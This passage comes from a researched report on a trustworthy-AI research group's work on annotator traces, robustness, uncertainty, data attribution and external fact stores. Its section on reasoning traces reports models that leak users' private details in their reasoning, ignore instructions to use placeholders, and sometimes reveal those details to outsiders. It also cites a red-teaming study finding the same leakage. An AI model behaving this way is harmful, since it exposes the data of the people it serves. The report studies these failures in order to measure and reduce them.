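| SI-Score, location | +1.7 | +2.1 | +3.3 |
| SI-Score, rotation | +0.3 | +3.6 | +4.9 |

Masks helped more where the background was the main difficulty, while clicks also improved ordinary accuracy. The changes are only roughly comparable, however, because the starting models differed. The model Han and colleagues trained scored 81.6% on ImageNet and 26.1% on ImageNet-A before they added clicks, while Chefer and colleagues started with one that scored 80.8% and 12.9%.

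The figure of 80 seconds per picture also makes masks seem more time-consuming than they need to be. RobustViT trained on only 1,500 masked pictures, three from each of 500 classes. Drawing these masks would take about 33 hours, whereas relabelling ImageNet to collect clicks took roughly 2,000. Collecting clicks takes less time if a team is about to label a new dataset and can record them as it goes, but drawing a small set of masks is much faster if the dataset already has labels.

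Automatic masks are a more serious challenge to the case for clicks, since they worked at least as well as hand-drawn ones and took no annotators' time. Chefer and colleagues obtained them from a transformer trained without labels. Their result is still compatible with the argument that labels alone don't determine the right cue, because the researchers had to decide that the object mattered and the background didn't. But they made that decision once for the whole dataset, so for this ambiguity, engineers could supply the missing knowledge with less work than annotators could.

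### Later uses of annotators' traces

Few researchers have directly followed up the click experiments. Sogang University's record of the paper by Han and colleagues lists two citations in Scopus and none in Web of Science. These databases miss many preprints, but the counts are very low for a 2023 paper at a major computer vision conference. Han and colleagues released the relabelled training sets as ImageNet-AB and COCO-AB, but by late 2026 no other team appeared to have published a model trained on either.

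To continue this work, Oh's Scalable Trustworthy AI group advertised a two-year postdoctoral position in Tübingen to build new datasets containing mouse traces, gaze, click histories, completion times and corrections. The group does not appear to have released a dataset from that project.

Language model researchers have independently developed a similar idea. Developers often train these models on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A choice shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly, so several teams have proposed using the time taken to choose as a clue to the strength of the preference. They build mainly on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. The evidence tends to reach the threshold sooner when the options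 differ more in value.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives formulas that show why timing could help. With the threshold set at 1, a difference in value of 2 leads people to choose the better option 98.2% of the time, and a difference of 4 raises this to 99.97%. It would take many choices to tell those two cases apart, but the average decision time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25 in the model's units. Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss that combines choices with times, and it estimated preferences more accurately than choices alone. They simulated all the response times with the same psychological model that the loss is based on, even in their most realistic test, which used pairs of generated images.

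Response times might also help when people disagree. If 70 people mildly prefer one answer and 30 strongly prefer the other, a count of choices can favour the first even though the second has the higher average value. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that response times can recover the average preference even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same threshold. They tested the method on synthetic data and on real choices between amounts of money paid at different dates, but not on language models. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that choices alone cannot always adapt a reward model to new people, and that adding response times solves this problem.

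Other work uses different traces. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) proposes rewards based on readers' gaze. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies learning from the corrections users make to a model's text. No single algorithm was always best, but a combination worked best in both domains tested. The paper leaves human evaluation to future work.

Echenique and colleagues urge dataset builders to record response times, much as Han and colleagues urged them to log clicks, and note that standard preference datasets do not yet include them. One exception is MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model answers. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used MultiPref's real response times to train a reward model to treat faster choices as stronger preferences. They ranked each worker's choices by speed separately, so that naturally slow workers would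 not distort the result.

The response times did not help. Agreement between annotators, another by-product of collecting several opinions, improved the model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 points. Kaufmann and colleagues averaged their results over 30 runs and included a control with random rankings. Like the random points, the random rankings helped a little, beating the main baseline on held-out MultiPref data but not on RewardBench 2. They suspect that the response times failed because the recorded times included rating and justifying each choice, which obscured how long the choice itself had taken.

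## The group's studies of robustness, uncertainty, explanation and privacy

Most of the research by Oh's group uses existing images, labels and models rather than annotators' traces. Its studies of robustness and uncertainty avoid the need for extra data or long training, while its studies of explanation and privacy mainly measure how serious a problem is.

### Making models disagree on hard images

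When several cues fit the training data equally well, researchers can train several models and push them towards different cues, hoping that some will rely on a cue that also holds on other data. An existing method, Agree to Disagree (A2D), rewards models for answering correctly on the training images and differently from one another on a separate set of unfamiliar, unlabelled images. Researchers have to find those unfamiliar images, and it isn't clear what they should be for a dataset as varied as ImageNet. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) removed the need for them by making the models disagree on the hardest training images instead.

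For each pair of models, A2D takes the class that one model considers most likely. If the two models give that class probabilities p and q, the penalty is

−log(p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

When both probabilities are 0.9, the penalty is −log 0.18, or 1.71. When one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it falls to 0.20. Rubinstein and colleagues multiply this penalty by a weight for each training image, equal to the image's loss divided by the square of the average loss in its batch. Early in training, when the average loss might be 2, an image with twice the average loss gets a weight of 1. Once the average has fallen to 0.5, such an image gets a weight of 4. Disagreement therefore counts for more when the models are good enough for their errors to indicate which images are hard. To save computing time, the researchers compared one random pair of models per batch and trained only the last two layers of a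 pretrained transformer.

On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, a single model scored 44.7%. Averaging the predictions of five diversified models raised this to 48.7%, and averaging fifty raised it to 53.8%. The original A2D scored 45.2% with five models, even though it had trained on unlabelled images from ImageNet-R. Part of the gain comes from the variety that different training settings produce. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, a single model scored 37.9%, fifty models trained with different settings scored 42.5%, and fifty diversified models scored 50.6%.

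Disagreement produces candidate models but doesn't identify the one that uses the right cue. When Rubinstein and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best of five models for each test set, the diversified models did no better than models trained with different settings. This fits the textbook's argument that choosing between cues requires information from outside the training data.

The researchers also used disagreement to detect unfamiliar images. They measured success by the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a familiar one (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement scored 0.977 on pictures from the nature collection iNaturalist, but a single model's ordinary confidence scored 0.958. The gain was larger on slightly corrupted photographs, from 0.615 to 0.681, but the five models that achieved it gave five different answers to almost every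 picture and had a classification accuracy of 1.0%. Other models would have to do the classifying. Rubinstein and colleagues also chose each detector by its performance on the test images, which would count as information leakage under the definition in the group's textbook.

The group's later robustness work, such as the 2025 study by Uselis and colleagues, has looked more at the training data themselves.

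### Predicting when a model may be wrong

In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) added an output head to an image classifier to estimate how wrong each answer is likely to be. The head learns to predict the classifier's loss, which is computed from the existing labels, so it needs no additional labels. It was meant to leave the classifier unchanged, unlike the extra head in the click experiments.

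Earlier versions of the method trained the classifier and the uncertainty head together, and the two tasks interfered with each other. Kirchhof and colleagues stopped the uncertainty head from altering the shared features, so they could compute the features once, store them and train only the small head on them. For a large vision transformer, this cut training on one graphics processor from 18 days to 2 hours and 26 minutes, excluding the time to compute the features. They also trained the head on pairs of images, requiring the image with the higher loss to receive an uncertainty at least 0.1 higher. The resulting values rank images from clear to doubtful but are not probabilities of error.

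On the large collection used for training, misclassified images received a higher uncertainty than correctly classified ones 79.1% of the time. Across twelve datasets that the head had not seen in training, the figure ranged from 49.5% to 75.8%, with seven below 66%. It was lowest for photographs of house numbers, where the head did no better than guessing. Kirchhof and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, the spread of the original classifier's probabilities over its 21,000 classes, which did better on five of the twelve datasets. The new head's main advantage is therefore convenience, since it is much smaller than the layer that produces those probabilities.

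The head's uncertainty estimates reflect ambiguity in the image itself. They rose when the researchers blurred or partly covered pictures, and they were higher for pictures to which people had given several labels or none. They were no higher for unfamiliar datasets than for the training images. Kirchhof and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a head meant for new datasets would be useless if it flagged every image as unfamiliar. But a sharp photograph of something the model has never seen could therefore receive a low uncertainty estimate.

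In a search for matching pet photographs, refusing the most uncertain 10% of queries lowered the error rate from 22.8% to 19.6%. If every refused query had been an error, the rate would have fallen to about 14.2%, so the refused queries included a fair share of the mistakes. Removing the most uncertain 10% of the stored pictures as well lowered the rate to 16.3%. However, the researchers selected the 10% within each class, and the class of a new query would be unknown in a working system.

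Scalable Trustworthy AI's publication list includes a later benchmark on separating different kinds of uncertainty, subtitled "specialized uncertainties for specialized tasks".

### Tracing answers back to training examples

Training data attribution explains a model's output by estimating which training examples caused it. If a classifier mistakes a dog for a wolf, the cause might be a mislabelled photograph that somebody could then correct. The usual definition of the influence of a training example z′ on a test image z is

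τ(z′, z) = L(z; model trained without z′) − L(z; model trained with z′)

where L is the model's loss on the test image. A positive value means that the example helped, because the loss is higher without it. Measuring this directly requires training another model for every example, so practical methods approximate it.

The measured influence of a training example also varies by chance, because networks trained on the same data differ if they start from different random parameters or process the images in a different order. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) examines whether influence can be distinguished from this randomness. The researchers used training sets of only 150 handwritten digits or 500 small photographs so that they could retrain without each image in turn. For each comparison, they took five late versions of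 the network from each of ten training runs, giving 50 models trained with the image and 50 without. They then tested whether the average difference in loss was distinguishable from zero.

The table gives the average p-value over all pairs of training and test images. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as distinguishable from noise.

| What varied between runs | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
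| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order of the images only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

For the photographs, noise outweighed the influence of a typical example. For the digits, influence was consistent when every run began from the same parameters, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain a particular model and knows its initial parameters. But that result came from a two-layer network. With a vision transformer, the p-value for the digits rose from 0.025 to 0.786, which suggests that attribution is harder for more complex models.

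In the digit experiment, none of the approximations' average estimates correlated with the measured influence. They followed the effect of one additional training step on an example, which changes a model slightly, whereas retraining without the example can produce a quite different model. One approximation gave highly consistent results (p = 0.003) where the true influence was noisy, so a consistent explanation can still be wrong.

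Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of images with a stable influence in most of their experiments, and recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. Finding them requires the repeated training that the approximations were meant to avoid. Even 150 digits, at ten runs each, require 1,500 extra runs.

The group also interviewed practitioners about explanations of this kind, and a later paper listed by Scalable Trustworthy AI calls for more "user-focused" research on them. Others have continued to develop the technique. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model's prediction becomes without them. The method can handle modern networks and performed competitively with existing methods.

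### Private data in reasoning traces

Large reasoning models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. Developers often treat the trace as internal, but other people can sometimes see or obtain it. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, including Oh, 2025) tested 13 openly available language models as personal assistants with access to a user's data. The main test used 20 invented people with 26 personal details each, in eight situations such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. For each of the 4,160 combinations, the model had to judge whether to share the detail, such as someone's age, which a doctor may need but a restaurant does not.

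Reasoning usually made the assistants more useful, but it did not always make them better at protecting private data. When the researchers forced models to reason for longer, the final answers became more cautious, but the reasoning traces contained more private data. When told to use placeholders instead of real details in the trace, most models did so less than 1% of the time. Models sometimes included private details in the final answer by accident, and outsiders could get some models to reveal them.

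As a remedy, Green and colleagues removed private details from the trace before the model gave its answer. This raised the average privacy score by 3.1 percentage points but lowered usefulness by 8.1. The study mainly measures the problem, and it complicates Oh's case for the "how" because a written record of a model's reasoning can help people check an answer but can also expose the data that went into it.

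The problem has persisted in newer models. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that in all four model families it tested with a thinking mode, some protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Again, telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

### From training signals to external knowledge

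In an August 2025 talk, *Deploying General AI in the Private World*, Oh argued that general-purpose AI was not yet ready to greatly increase productivity, despite its progress in mathematics and coding. Oh named three obstacles: conveying in enough detail what people want, managing the feedback needed to align and debug systems, and ensuring privacy, legal compliance and trustworthiness.

By 2026, Scalable Trustworthy AI had made "knowledge-intelligence separation" its central approach. An editable store outside the model would hold the facts, while the model would keep the ability to reason and generalise. The group compares this to the separation of code from data in the 1960s, which it credits with making the modern software industry possible. A company can correct a customer's address in a database, for example, without rewriting the program that prints its invoices. An ordinary language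 model has no single place to make such a correction, because training spreads facts across parameters that also have other uses.

Separation should make attribution simpler, because a record of which entry the model looked up can show where a fact came from without retraining. People could correct a fact by editing its entry or delete it by removing the entry, which matters for complying with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The group also expects separation to make it faster to adapt a model to a new user or organisation.

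This remedy differs from recording clicks because it moves factual information out of the model instead of adding a training signal about cues. A model that looks up every fact could still reason from a spurious cue. It could also repeat private data in its reasoning, because such data can come from its instructions, as it did in *Leaky Thoughts*, and not only from its memory. Oh has not abandoned the earlier aim, and a biography on the Scalable Trustworthy AI website still lists obtaining human supervision and guidance as an interest.

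The group says that trust problems are "blocking the widespread adoption of AI", and Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca. But AI is already very widely used, so it is more plausible that trust problems are limiting productivity gains than adoption. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) cites growth of just 0.2% in US output per hour over the year to late 2025, after adjusting for how hard people and machines were working. That figure does not show that mistrust is the cause, and Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, attribute missing gains to human and environmental factors in organisations more generally.

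### Deleting facts from an external memory

The most direct evidence on separation comes from other researchers. In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to look up facts instead of memorising them. Marks in the training text show which words state a fact. The training loss excludes those words, so the model is not directly trained to reproduce them and instead learns to form a query that matches the fact. When the trained model signals a lookup, the software inserts the text of the closest entry in the store, and the model continues from there.

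The method therefore needs a new kind of training information: marks that separate facts from other text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 60,000 documents, and Feldman and colleagues used these to train two smaller models that marked the rest. This resembles what Oh called for in 2022, but with AI models instead of human annotators.

The table compares their 360-million-parameter model with an ordinary one trained on the same collection of Wikipedia and web text. The scores are percentages.

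| Test | Ordinary model | With the store | Same model, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified (difficult facts) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual sentences) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The store provides most of the model's factual knowledge, but some remains in the weights. With the store off, the model still completed a third of the T-REx sentences, although it may have guessed some from the wording. Its biographies were also more accurate than the ordinary model's.

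To test deletion, Feldman and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark with questions about 200 invented authors. They added the authors' biographies to the store, trained the model further on marked text about them, and then deleted the entries for 5% of the authors. On questions about those authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one never trained on them, and the model remained as useful as before. A standard method that removes facts by changing the weights made a comparable model less useful. This is a good result for separation, but it depends on marking the facts before training. If the marking software missed a fact, the model would store it in its weights, and deleting an entry would not remove it.

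Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined an earlier model of the same type, whose store holds each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In 12,228 tests, they deleted a fact and its known aliases, then asked the model for the fact with the store on and off. With the store off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With the store on, it did so in 0.7% of tests on the original database and in up to 13.6% on databases built to make deletion difficult.

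Almost all of these answers came through related entries. In one case, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but another entry still gave it as the seat of the US government. The percentages also understate the problem, because the model often failed to answer correctly even before deletion. It had been right about 33% of the time on the most difficult databases, so 13.6% is about two-fifths of its earlier success rate. On the original database, the equivalent figure is about 1.5%.

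The 0.11% figure may understate how much knowledge the weights contain. Raeesi and Roed used settings that made the model more likely to look facts up. With the store off, each lookup returned "unknown", which may have made the model less likely to answer. Feldman and colleagues prevented their model from attempting lookups, so it had to answer from its weights. The models and questions also differed, so the two results do not directly conflict, but blocking lookups is probably the stricter test of what a model has memorised.

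Finding every copy of a fact may be even harder in the newer system. Its larger store has about 2.2 billion entries taken from ordinary text, where the same personal detail can appear in many documents and in different words. The TOFU test used a small set of invented biographies, so it provides little evidence of how well deletion would work for a real person whose details appear across the web.
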